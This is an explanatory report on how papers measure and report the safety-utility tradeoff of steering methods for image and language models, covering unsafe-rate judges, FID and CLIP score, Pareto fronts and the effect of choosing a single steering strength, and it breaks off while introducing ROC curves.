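# Measuring and reporting the safety-utility tradeoff of steering methods

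## What is a steering method, and what do its results tables report?

A steering method changes a generative model's output while the model runs, without changing the weights it learned in training. Researchers use steering to make image models less likely to produce nudity and gore, and language models more likely to refuse dangerous requests. The safety-utility tradeoff arises because steering usually also makes images match the user's request less closely, or makes answers to ordinary questions worse. Most methods have an adjustable number, the steering strength, that lets a developer choose how much utility to give up for how much safety. To compare methods, papers report how often unsafe output still gets through and how good the harmless output remains, in a table with a row for each method.

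### Pushing an image away from a concept

Most published measurements come from Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model. Its developers trained it on more than two billion captioned web images and did not remove the explicit ones, as *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) points out. That paper set the pattern for much of the later work.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and cleans it up over about 50 steps. At each step $t$ a neural network takes the current noisy image $z_t$ (in a compressed form, the "latent") and estimates the noise in it, and the sampler subtracts a little of that estimate. To make the picture follow the prompt, the sampler computes the estimate twice, once with the prompt $c_p$ and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

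$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,[\epsilon(z_t,c_p) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

The guidance scale $s_g$ sets how closely the picture follows the text. The technique is called classifier-free guidance, and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) runs it in reverse. The authors wrote a list of things the picture should not contain ("hate, harassment, violence, suffering" and so on, through nudity to cruelty), computed a third noise estimate from that text, $c_S$, and subtracted its direction:

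$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s_g\,[\epsilon(z_t,c_p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,[\epsilon(z_t,c_S) - \epsilon(z_t)]$$

The strength sits in $\mu$, which takes a separate value for every element of the latent. Where the prompt's estimate exceeds the unsafe estimate by a threshold $\lambda$ or more, $\mu$ is zero and nothing happens. Elsewhere it is

$$\mu = \min(1,\; s_S\,|\epsilon(z_t,c_p) - \epsilon(z_t,c_S)|)$$

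so a larger $\lambda$ exposes more of the picture to the push, and a larger $s_S$ brings more elements up to the ceiling of 1. (The original paper prints "max" in this formula, though its text describes a clip. Yu and Moon (2025), in *SP-Guard*, write "min", which is what a clip needs.)

SLD also has a warm-up period, during which the push stays off so that the composition can form, and a momentum term with two parameters. "Strength" in SLD is therefore five numbers, which are bundled into four named settings (weak, medium, strong and max). From weak to max, $s_S$ rises from 200 to 5,000, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, and the warm-up shrinks from 15 steps to none. On prompts that would otherwise yield nudity, the medium setting tended to produce something like a bikini, and the two stronger ones something closer to a dress.

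The same idea works further upstream, on the prompt embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts the user's text. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, predict the finished picture from the half-finished one, score the prediction with a safety function $g$, and nudge the embedding $c$ in whichever direction raises the score:

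$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g$$

Here $\rho$ is the strength, and in their tests a larger $\rho$ made the pictures both safer and less like the originals.

### Adding a vector to a language model's activations

A language model has no picture to clean up, but it does have intermediate states. As text passes through the model's layers, each position in the text carries a long vector of numbers, its activations, and every layer modifies that vector. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced a simple way to interfere. Take a few hundred questions, each with two opposite answers, for example one that refuses and one that complies. Record the activations for both, subtract, and average the differences. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes the recipe as

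$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}), \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

where $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the refusing and the complying answer to question $i$, $x$ is the activation vector at one chosen layer during normal use, and $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied a vector of this kind, refusal minus non-refusal, to Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, trying every layer in turn.

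Activations are larger in some layers and models than in others, so the same coefficient $\alpha$ can produce a large relative change or a small one. Raj therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer.

Newer steering methods for image models also use activations. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steers two more recent image models, FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, by replacing each activation $a$ with $(1-\beta)a + \beta\hat a$, where $\hat a$ is a safer reconstruction of $a$ and $\beta$ is the steering strength.

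### Why edited models appear in the same tables

Results tables for steering methods often include concept-erasure methods, which do not steer the model but alter its weights so that it can no longer draw, for example, a naked body. They change the weights because anyone who has an open model's code and weights can remove a run-time safeguard, as *OPSD-Erase* (2026) notes. However, changing the weights may unintentionally damage other abilities, according to *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026).

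Both approaches produce images, so researchers can score them the same way. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual evaluation of erasure, in which a classifier checks whether the concept still appears, and FID and CLIP score (defined below) measure what happened to everything else. Na and colleagues accordingly put both approaches in one quality table, with fine-tuned models in one block and run-time methods in the next. An edited model's strength is fixed in its weights, so testing it at a second strength requires editing the model again, while a steering method only needs a new value for its strength setting.

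### The prompts, the judges and the scores

The standard table has an unsafe half and a quality half, and both go back to the evaluation of SLD.

For the unsafe half, Schramowski and colleagues looked for prompts that lead to inappropriate images. They searched Lexica, a site that collects prompts real users had typed into Stable Diffusion, with 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts, which they named I2P, for "inappropriate image prompts". A standard text-toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5% of the prompts, but unsteered Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images from them 39% of the time.

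Software labelled the images (ten per prompt, so about 47,000 for each setting). This report uses "judge" to mean whatever does the labelling. In 2022 the judge was a pair of detectors, and they remain the usual choices.

- notai-tech's *NudeNet* takes an image and returns a list of body parts, each with a box around it and a confidence score. Its 18 labels include exposed genitalia but also faces and covered feet, so a researcher has to decide which labels count and above what score. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. *TRCE* (2025), an erasure paper, counts any exposed body part that scores above 0.45.
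- Q16 covers the wider notion of inappropriate content. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it to help people document large image datasets. It is named after a question in a standard dataset questionnaire, about content that might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. They started from CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space, and tuned it on photographs that volunteers had rated from immoral to moral.

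The unsafe rate is the share of outputs that the judge labels unsafe on a stated set of prompts. When the prompts are adversarial (written or optimised to defeat safeguards), papers usually call it the attack success rate. Some papers also use that name for ordinary prompts, and some report the complement, a defence success rate. Even with a perfect judge, the rate depends on whether it is counted per image or per prompt. Xue and colleagues generate ten images per prompt and report both. On I2P, unsteered FLUX.1 Dev has an unsafe rate of 24.7% per image, and 54.0% per prompt if a prompt counts as unsafe when any of its ten images is unsafe.

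The quality half of the table uses benign prompts, which the model should fulfil. These prompts usually come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. COCO-30k is a set of 30,000 of these captions. Two scores summarise the results.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, takes two sets of images and no text. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) defined it as follows. Run every image through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and keep the features from its last pooling layer. Compute the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of the features for the generated set, and the same for the real set ($m_w$, $C_w$). Then

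$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. *TRCE* uses the unedited model's images instead of photographs as the second set, so its FID measures how much the edited model's images differ from the original model's.

CLIP score measures how closely an image matches a text, and higher is better. CLIP converts the image and the text to vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, averaged over all the pairs. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) designed it in *CLIPScore* to rate captions for a given picture, but image-generation papers use it to rate pictures for a given prompt. They multiply the cosine by 2.5 because the raw values they saw ranged only from about 0 to 0.4. Most steering papers seem to skip that step, and some multiply by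 100 instead, so 0.310 in one table and 31.96 in another are on the same scale once the second is divided by 100.

Schramowski and colleagues already had doubts in 2022 about how well these two scores track what users care about, and they also ran a user study. Their original format reported SLD at four strengths. The unsafe rate fell from 39% with no steering to 29%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the weak, medium, strong and max settings, while FID rose from 14.4 to 15.8, 16.9, 18.3 and 18.8.

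Results tables in language-model papers have the same two halves, safety and utility, but different columns. The safety half reports a rate of refusal or of harmful compliance. For utility, Raj uses accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense. Other evaluations measure the over-refusal rate, which is the share of benign prompts that the model refuses.

### One table, column by column

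SP-Guard is a descendant of SLD. During the first ten steps it compares the direction in which the prompt pushes the image with the direction of the unsafe concept, and takes the similarity as a risk score for that prompt. It then pushes in proportion to the risk, and only on the elements of the latent where the unsafe concept's signal is strongest. Its strength is a multiplier, $\lambda_{\max}$, which Yu and Moon set to 4.0 for their main table. Every row uses Stable Diffusion 1.4. These are the results for two of their four unsafe prompt sets, with the COCO columns:

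| Method | I2P unsafe (%) ↓ | I2P LPIPS ↓ | Ring-A-Bell unsafe (%) ↓ | COCO-30k FID ↓ | COCO-30k CLIP ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.16 | – | 78.51 | 19.36 | 0.310 |
| Negative prompt | 14.68 | 0.45 | 72.70 | 24.69 | 0.301 |
| SEGA | 13.94 | 0.32 | 61.30 | 23.40 | 0.301 |
| SLD-weak | 19.45 | 0.17 | 74.69 | 20.65 | 0.308 |
| SLD-medium | 15.27 | 0.34 | 68.00 | 22.51 | 0.303 |
| SLD-strong | 11.56 | 0.45 | 52.73 | 25.83 | 0.296 |
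| SLD-max | 9.97 | 0.56 | 33.83 | 33.85 | 0.288 |
| SP-Guard | 11.23 | 0.39 | 25.45 | 20.78 | 0.304 |

(A negative prompt replaces the "no prompt" estimate in classifier-free guidance with an estimate for the unwanted concept. SEGA is another guidance method.)

The first column is the unsafe rate on I2P, averaged over four detectors: Q16, NudeNet, the safety filter that ships with Stable Diffusion, and a classifier called MHSC. Without steering, the rate is 25%, whereas Schramowski and colleagues reported 39% in 2022 for the same model and prompts. The difference is probably due to how the detectors were combined. The 2022 rate counted an image as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it, so the second detector could only raise the rate, whereas a lenient detector can lower an average.

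LPIPS, in the second column, measures the perceptual distance between the steered image and the one the unsteered model makes from the same prompt. Lower is better up to a point, since a method that works has to change the image when the prompt is unsafe.

Ring-A-Bell, a set of adversarial prompts, is clearly harder. Three quarters of the unsteered images are unsafe, and SLD-weak barely helps. The full table has two more adversarial sets, MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiff. Yu and Moon fairly summarize SP-Guard's safety as comparable to SLD-max's, but the results vary by prompt set. SP-Guard is much safer on Ring-A-Bell and less safe on the other three sets, by 1.3 points on I2P and 6.7 on MMA-Diffusion.

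The last two columns come from the benign COCO captions and give the strongest evidence for SP-Guard, whose FID is 20.78 against 33.85 for SLD-max. The full table adds a CLIP score on DrawBench, a smaller set of benign prompts. Yu and Moon write that SP-Guard beats every baseline except SLD-weak on image quality, but SLD-medium also scores higher than SP-Guard on DrawBench, 0.301 to 0.299.

### Operating points, dominance and the Pareto front

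Each row of that table is an operating point, meaning the safety and utility measured for one method at one fixed setting. The four SLD rows trace a tradeoff curve, the set of operating points a method reaches as its strength varies. Going from medium to strong lowers the unsafe rate on I2P by 3.7 points and raises FID by 3.3. Going from strong to max lowers the unsafe rate by only 1.6 more points and raises FID by another 8.0. On Ring-A-Bell, going from strong to max lowers the unsafe rate by 19 points, so whether that step is worthwhile depends on which prompts the developer expects. SP-Guard has a single row in the table, though Yu and Moon also vary $\lambda_{\max}$ from 2.0 to 6.0 in a separate plot.

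One operating point dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If we compare only the unsafe rate on I2P and FID on COCO-30k, SP-Guard (11.23, 20.78) dominates SLD-strong (11.56, 25.83) because it is lower on both. It also dominates SLD-medium, SEGA and the negative prompt, but not SLD-max, which has a lower unsafe rate, or SLD-weak, whose FID is 0.13 lower.

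The Pareto front is the set of points that no other point dominates. Here it consists of no steering, SLD-weak, SP-Guard and SLD-max. The four can't be ranked from these numbers alone, because the best choice depends on the user's priorities. SLD-max suits someone who wants the fewest unsafe images regardless of other metrics, while no steering suits someone who cares only about FID.

Which methods are on the Pareto front depends on which measures are included. When LPIPS on I2P is added, SLD-medium and SEGA return to the front because both change the image less than SP-Guard does. SLD-strong and the negative prompt stay off the front because SP-Guard beats them on all three measures.

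## What goes wrong when each method is reported at a single setting?

In Yu and Moon's table, SLD-max is safer on I2P but SP-Guard has the better FID, so the table doesn't show which method has the better tradeoff. At a higher strength, SP-Guard might match SLD-max on safety and keep the better FID, or its images might deteriorate before it becomes that safe. Yu and Moon vary SP-Guard's strength in a separate plot, but that plot includes only two settings of SLD.

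The problem is general, since the authors of a table pick which point on each method's tradeoff curve to report. Suppose one method's row is safer and another's has better image quality. There are four possible explanations:

- Both methods have the same curve, and the authors set one of them further along it.
- The safer method has the better curve. If its users turned it down until it was only as safe as its rival, it would have the better images too.
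- The less safe method has the better curve, and would win on both counts if its users turned it up.
- The curves cross, so each method is better over part of the range.

All four are compatible with the same two rows, so a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the methods or from the steering strengths their authors chose.

### Two methods whose curves cross

Crossing curves cause the most trouble, because the choice of strengths can then produce any result. Here are two invented methods, each at four strengths, with the same prompts and the same judge:

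| Strength | A: unsafe (%) ↓ | A: CLIP ↑ | B: unsafe (%) ↓ | B: CLIP ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 0.310 | 20 | 0.304 |
| Moderate | 12 | 0.306 | 12 | 0.302 |
| Strong | 8 | 0.296 | 8 | 0.300 |
| Maximal | 5 | 0.280 | 5 | 0.297 |

Method A reduces utility only slightly at low settings, but starts to ruin the images as the setting increases. Method B reduces utility as soon as it is switched on, perhaps because it rewrites every prompt, but turning it up does little more harm. If we draw straight lines between the points, the two curves cross at an unsafe rate of 10% and a CLIP score of 0.301.

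Now suppose three papers compare A and B, all with correct numbers. The paper introducing A compares A at moderate strength (12%, 0.306) with B at mild strength (20%, 0.304). A is better on both measures, so A dominates. The paper introducing B compares B at maximal strength (5%, 0.297) with A at strong (8%, 0.296), and B dominates. The third paper compares A at moderate with B at strong, and neither dominates.

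Setting both methods to "moderate" wouldn't make the comparison neutral either, because the labels are arbitrary and one method's "moderate" may be as strong as another's "maximal". We need results from several settings of each method to reach the useful conclusion that A is better for a developer who can accept an unsafe rate above 10%, and B is better for one who can't. Which group a developer belongs to depends on how common unsafe requests are and how harmful each kind of error is.

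### How far the choice of strength moves the numbers

Authors can get very different results from the same method by changing its setting. *PromptSafe* (2025), a prompt-tuning method for image models, is trained with a weight $\lambda$ that balances removing unsafe content against preserving harmless content. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.8 lowered the unsafe rate from 66.5% to 1.0%, but the images matched their prompts less closely. The paper reasonably recommends 0.6 to 0.7, but a reader with other priorities would pick another value.

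Authors can have good reasons for avoiding the most effective setting. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) steers language models whose stored knowledge conflicts with the text they are given. Some of its main results use weaker coefficients than the most effective ones, because the most effective ones did worse in checks for side effects. The paper also found that the steering effect tends to peak and then decline as strength rises, since steering too strongly can stop the model from responding normally. Past the peak, a method steers less effectively and does more damage. Authors who test a rival method only at such a strength, even by accident, would make it look worse than it is.

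The strength given to rivals matters as much as the strength of the new method. Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, introduced CRG, which estimates at each denoising step how strongly an unwanted concept is present and pushes just hard enough to bring the estimate below a threshold (in practice they amplify the push somewhat). One of its rivals is Dynamic Negative Guidance (DNG), which sets its push according to the estimated probability that the concept is present. The main table has a single row for DNG. An appendix varies its temperature, which acts as a strength setting:

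| Method | P4D attack success (%) ↓ | UnlearnAtk (%) ↓ | MMA-Diffusion (%) ↓ | CLIP ×100 ↑ | FID ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNG, 0.5 | 51.7 | 43.7 | 72.8 | 31.27 | 53.55 |
| DNG, 1.0 | 33.1 | 29.6 | 25.6 | 31.01 | 54.74 |
| DNG, 1.5 (main table) | 22.5 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 30.79 | 55.97 |
| DNG, 2.0 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 30.53 | 57.25 |
| CRG | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 30.85 | 36.05 |

(P4D and UnlearnAtk are also sets of adversarial prompts.)

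Choi and colleagues report that CRG cuts attack success on UnlearnAtk by 51% relative to the strongest earlier method, a concept-erasure technique called UCE, which has an attack success rate of 12.0%. If the main table had used DNG at temperature 2.0, DNG would have been the strongest rival at 7.0%, and the cut would have been about 16%. On MMA-Diffusion, DNG is slightly safer than CRG at the setting in the main table, and at 2.0 it lets through half as many unsafe images.

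CRG still has the lowest attack success on P4D and UnlearnAtk at every DNG temperature tested, and the stronger DNG settings have worse CLIP scores and much worse FID. Choi and colleagues also plot CLIP score against attack success for CRG, DNG and ordinary negative prompting. The claim that CRG has a better tradeoff than DNG mostly holds across these temperatures, but the size of its safety advantage depends heavily on which DNG setting is reported.

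### A sweep of negative prompts

Chang, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, swept both their own method and its main rival. An ordinary negative prompt has fixed text. Their version pauses at ten of the 50 denoising steps, predicts the finished picture, and asks a vision-language model (VLM) to name anything inappropriate in it. The answer becomes the negative prompt for the steps that follow. The strength of either version is the guidance scale on the negative prompt. These are the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with quality measured on 100 COCO captions:

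| Negative prompt | Scale | P4D attack success (%) ↓ | CLIP ↑ | FID ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7.5 | 29.8 | 0.313 | 107.3 |
| Fixed | 15 | 5.3 | 0.296 | 136.1 |
| Fixed | 20 | 0.0 | 0.277 | 152.5 |
| VLM-guided | 7.5 | 49.7 | 0.312 | 8.0 |
| VLM-guided | 15 | 22.5 | 0.311 | 12.9 |
| VLM-guided | 20 | 11.3 | 0.311 | 15.3 |
| VLM-guided | 25 | 8.6 | 0.311 | 15.1 |

Raising the scale of the fixed prompt from 7.5 to 20 reduces attack success from 30% to 0%, but it also lowers the CLIP score from 0.313 to 0.277 and raises FID from 107 to 153. A reader who saw only the result at 7.5 would conclude that the method follows prompts as well as the unsteered model does (0.312) but lets many attacks through, while a reader who saw only the result at 20 would conclude that it stops every attack in this test but follows prompts much less closely.

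The choice of rows also determines which method looks safer. With the fixed prompt at a scale of 7.5 and the VLM-guided method at 20, the VLM-guided method lets through well under half as many unsafe images. But with both at 15, the fixed prompt lets through about a quarter as many as the VLM-guided method. The same scale can produce different amounts of steering because the two methods apply it to different text. The fixed prompt lists everything forbidden for every image, while the VLM may name one body part or nothing.

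Chang and colleagues conclude that at least one VLM-guided point dominates each fixed point, but their results on P4D contradict this. The fixed prompt has attack success rates of 5.3% and 0.0% at scales 15 and 20, while no VLM-guided setting gets below 8.6%, so among the settings tested, only the fixed prompt suits a developer who needs a rate below 8%. The sweep does show that a developer who wants to keep the CLIP score around 0.31 gets far more safety from the VLM-guided method, though generation is slower (about 30 seconds per image against 12). The VLM-guided sweep may also have stopped too early. Going from 20 to 25 lowered attack success by another 2.7 points with no loss of CLIP score, so testing a scale of 30 or 40 might have shown whether the method can dominate the remaining fixed points.

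### Strength 3 for one model, strength 5 for the others

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, tested whether a safety vector from a language model also works in an image model. They computed the vector by averaging the difference in the language model's activations over 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. To translate it into the activation space of the image model's text encoder, they fitted three maps on 27,000 harmless texts: one that can rotate the space but not stretch it (which they call SVD), a ridge regression, which can also stretch it, and a small neural network. They then added the translated vector to the text encoder's activations with strength $\alpha$.

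They tried $\alpha$ up to 7 on three image models and up to 4 on Z-Image-Turbo, which is more sensitive. The main table uses $\alpha = 3$ for Z-Image-Turbo and $\alpha = 5$ for the others. It compares SVD with ridge regression twelve times, once for each pairing of three source language models with four image models. In eleven of these comparisons, SVD has the lower unsafe rate on I2P, while ridge has the better CLIP score and FID. For example, with Llama 3.1 as the source and Qwen-Image as the target, SVD has an unsafe rate of 8.7%, a CLIP score of 0.297 and an FID of 43.1, while ridge has 17.1%, 0.319 and 33.9.

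Poppi and colleagues infer that the choice of map determines the tradeoff. They may be right, but we would see the same pattern if both maps gave the same tradeoff curve and the SVD vector had more effect at $\alpha = 5$. A ridge vector at $\alpha = 7$ might have exactly the same unsafe rate and CLIP score as the SVD vector at $\alpha = 5$. Their sweep contains some of the evidence needed to check this, but they plot the unsafe rate and the CLIP score separately against $\alpha$, so a reader has to pair the values up by eye.

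One of their ablations involves two points on a single curve. The full method rescales the translated vector $\tilde v$ to a standard length before use:

$$v = \beta\,\|v_s\|\,\frac{\tilde v}{\|\tilde v\|}$$

where $v_s$ is the original vector and $\beta$ is the ratio of typical activation sizes in the two models. The ablation skips this step and adds $\alpha\tilde v$ instead of $\alpha v$. Poppi and colleagues found that steering was weaker and less stable without rescaling when they used the same values of $\alpha$. But $v$ and $\tilde v$ point in the same direction, so any push available with one is available with the other at a different $\alpha$. Rescaling therefore can't improve the tradeoff curve. It helps in another way, by making a given $\alpha$ mean roughly the same thing for different maps and models.

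The same study included a random vector as a control. It lowered the unsafe rate from 38.4% to 22.2% on Qwen-Image and from 30.4% to 17.1% on Z-Image-Turbo, presumably because it damaged the pictures. CLIP scores fell from 0.332 to 0.279 and from 0.319 to 0.274, respectively. Ridge vectors were safer than the random one on both models and had better CLIP scores and FID, so they clearly don't work only by damaging the pictures. This is less clear for SVD on Z-Image-Turbo. With Llama as the source, SVD lowered the unsafe rate to 0.2%, but its CLIP score of 0.249 and FID of 73.5 were both much worse than the random vector's. A stronger random vector that did as much damage might also have removed nearly all the unsafe content, and the study can't rule this out because it reports the random vector at only one setting.

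### SteerScope: whole curves for 23 methods

Language-model researchers have gone furthest in comparing curves. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation suite called SteerScope and used it to test 23 methods on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, and the other four are baselines, consisting of two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning.

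The task is to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, whatever the question. Yang and colleagues drew 500 concepts from a public list of features that researchers had found inside Gemma models. The suite has 15 measures. One is efficacy: GPT-4o-mini rates from 0 to 2 how clearly the answer expresses the concept. Eleven are side effects:

- fluency, and whether the answer still addresses the question;
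- accuracy on tests of knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, truthfulness and following precise instructions;
- two measures of social bias;
- compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

The last three cover how well the steering carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the number and choice of training examples.

To draw the curves, Yang and colleagues ran most of the adjustable methods at 14 strengths. At each strength $f$ they computed how far each side-effect measure $j$ had fallen from its unsteered score $x_{0,j}$, as a fraction of the measure's range $s_j$, and averaged the eleven results:

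$$\text{side effects}(f) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_{0,j}-x_{f,j}}{s_j}$$

The sign flips for measures where lower is better. A value of 0.10 means the measures got worse by 10% of their range on average. Plotting this value against concept expression gives one curve per method, cut off where concept expression peaks.

Stronger steering generally brought larger side effects. No activation method, at any strength on either model, beat prompting on efficacy without also causing larger side effects. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a short instruction to bring in the concept, and the researchers put it before the question.

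A different method wins when the measures are combined into a single score. AxBench, an earlier benchmark, ranks methods by the harmonic mean of concept expression, relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues computed that score for each method at its best strength. The strongest activation method was A-PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of prompting on the activations and adjusts how strongly it steers at each token. In their English test it beat prompting on both models, with gains of 0.95 against 0.84 on the smaller one and 1.18 against 1.03 on the larger. On the smaller model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.31 points, against 0.96 for prompting, but lost 0.48 points of relevance to the question, against 0.11. The harmonic mean happens to favour A-PSR's larger gain in concept expression despite its larger loss of relevance.

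The finding also doesn't establish that prompting is better in general. Yang and colleagues tested their main prompting method at only one strength, which gives a single point rather than a tradeoff curve. No activation method dominates that point, but it doesn't dominate A-PSR, which someone who needs more concept expression may still prefer. Changing a prompt's wording can also make it stronger or weaker. The other prompting baseline tells the model to mention the concept even if it makes no sense. On the larger model, it raised concept expression slightly more than A-PSR did (1.45 points against 1.41) but reduced relevance much more.

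Averaging eleven measures with equal weights is debatable, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In at least 99.8% of draws, no other method dominated prompting when all weightings were equally likely. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, this held in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. The result is therefore fairly robust, except for people who care about only one or two side effects.

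The evidence for safety steering is indirect, because the targets in SteerScope are mostly general concepts and safety appears only among the side effects. Comparing the tradeoff of a refusal vector with that of an instruction to refuse dangerous requests could give a different result, since attackers write jailbreak prompts specifically to override instructions.

### The case for reporting one setting

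*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends plotting each method's results across a range of settings and comparing the Pareto fronts, partly because readers may otherwise suspect that the authors picked a setting that favors their method. Authors who still report one setting can give three reasons.

The most obvious obstacle to testing several strengths is compute time. Poppi and colleagues needed about 19 seconds per image for Flux1-Dev on an A100 GPU. They use 4,703 prompts to test safety and 5,000 to test quality, so one setting would take about 51 GPU-hours at one image per prompt. Testing ten methods at six strengths each would take about 3,000 hours, which is a serious obstacle for a university group. But compute time varies a lot between models. Flux1-Schnell takes about one second per image, so a setting would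 take under three hours. Authors can also sweep on a smaller sample and keep the full evaluation for a few settings, as Poppi and colleagues did by using 300 benign prompts for the sweep. Three or four strengths per method would have been enough to reveal the crossing in the invented example.

Continuity is another reason to report a single setting, since readers can compare new tables with old ones if everyone runs SLD at its named settings. In practice, the numbers often aren't comparable. Choi and colleagues ran SAFREE, which filters unsafe directions out of the prompt embedding, with two samplers on the same image model. Its attack success on P4D was 52.9% with one sampler and 37.7% with the other. Where results are comparable, a sweep can preserve continuity by including the customary setting as a point on the curve.

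The best argument for reporting a single setting is that people use a product at one setting, usually the default. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) defend their design on these grounds in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Goodfire's Auto Steer at the strength the company recommends. The tool finds and adjusts features inside a language model to match a written request such as "be funny". On 171 exam questions, Llama 8B answered 46% correctly with Auto Steer and 66% with a plain prompt asking for the same behaviour. For the larger Llama 70B, the scores were 73% and 87%.

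This is good evidence about the default, which most users of the tool would have got, but weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that such methods face "fundamental" tradeoffs. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that lower strengths might change behaviour while preserving accuracy, and that the damage may be specific to the default. The argument from deployment also doesn't apply to the developer who chooses the default, because that choice requires comparing the tradeoff at several strengths.

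### When a single point is enough

A single point from each method is enough when one point dominates the other and the only question is which of those two settings to use. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) has a clear example. It introduces a controller that sits on top of an existing safeguard and decides at each denoising step whether to suppress, hold back or leave the safeguard alone. The paper compares this controller with SGF, another add-on, with both running on top of SAFREE:

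| Method | Ring-A-Bell (%) ↓ | UnlearnDiff (%) ↓ | MMA-Diffusion (%) ↓ | FID ↓ | CLIP ×100 ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE + SGF | 5.1 | 16.4 | 42.3 | 23.73 | 30.36 |
| SAFREE + new controller | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 20.95 | 30.36 |

The new controller does better than the SGF row in four columns and ties in the fifth, and it also does better on a second safety score that the paper reports for each prompt set. Nobody who trusts these measures has a reason to prefer the SGF row, whatever their priorities. By contrast, adding the controller to SLD makes SLD much safer and improves its FID but lowers its CLIP score from 29.28 to 28.65, so the choice between those two rows depends on how much the reader values each measure.

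Sprejer and colleagues also found that, on Llama 8B, combining Auto Steer with a prompt scored higher than Auto Steer alone on behaviour, coherence and accuracy. Someone committed to the default strength should therefore add the prompt. On Llama 70B, the combination was more coherent and accurate but changed behaviour less, so it wasn't better on all three measures.

A method that dominates another at one pair of settings may not dominate it at others. In the invented example, A's row dominates B's in one table, and the reverse is true in another. A single point can rarely dominate a rival's entire curve, because every steering method's curve includes strength zero, which is the unsteered model with its quality intact. To dominate that point, a method would have to improve safety without reducing quality.

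A more realistic goal is to show that a new method reaches a point its rivals can't. One point from the new method is enough for this if the authors test the rivals across a range of settings. CRG passes this test against DNG on P4D, with an attack success of 2.6% at a CLIP score of 30.85. Every DNG setting that Choi and colleagues report with a CLIP score at least that high, including variants that cap the size of its push, has an attack success of 19% or more. Authors usually do the reverse, as Yu and Moon did when they varied their own method and reported two points for SLD. That shows how sensitive the new method is to its settings, but not whether a better-tuned rival would have matched it.

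A method can dominate another in the table without being better if CLIP score and FID miss damage that users would notice, or if the judge misses more of one method's unsafe images than the other's. Ties aside, adding a measure can remove dominance but not create it, so authors who report fewer measures will find dominance more often. The comparison between SGF and the new controller uses only nudity prompts to measure safety, and adding a column for violence could still remove the dominance.

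## Can a steering method be evaluated like a classifier, with an ROC curve?

When neither of two operating points dominates the other, as with SP-Guard and SLD-max, the choice between them depends on how harmful each kind of failure is and how often it happens. People who build classifiers face the same choice, for example when a bank decides how readily to flag a payment as fraud. Their standard tool is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It works fairly well for language models that either refuse or answer, but less well for image models, mainly because FID isn't an error rate.

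### Refusals as true and false positives

A fraud classifier gives each payment a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud (true positives) but also flags more legitimate payments (false positives). The ROC curve plots the true positive rate, on the vertical axis, against the false positive rate at each threshold. A perfect classifier reaches the top left corner, and one that flags payments at random stays on the diagonal.

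A steering method fits the same plot if we translate each part:

| Classifier | Steering method |
|---|---|
| Positive case | Harmful prompt |
| Negative case | Benign prompt |
| True positive rate | Share of harmful prompts that get a safe output |
| False positive rate | Share of benign prompts that the method spoils or the model refuses |
| Threshold | Steering strength |

The true positive rate is then one minus the unsafe rate. For a language model, the false positive rate is the over-refusal rate. For an image model, someone has to decide when an image counts as spoiled before the false positive rate can be computed.

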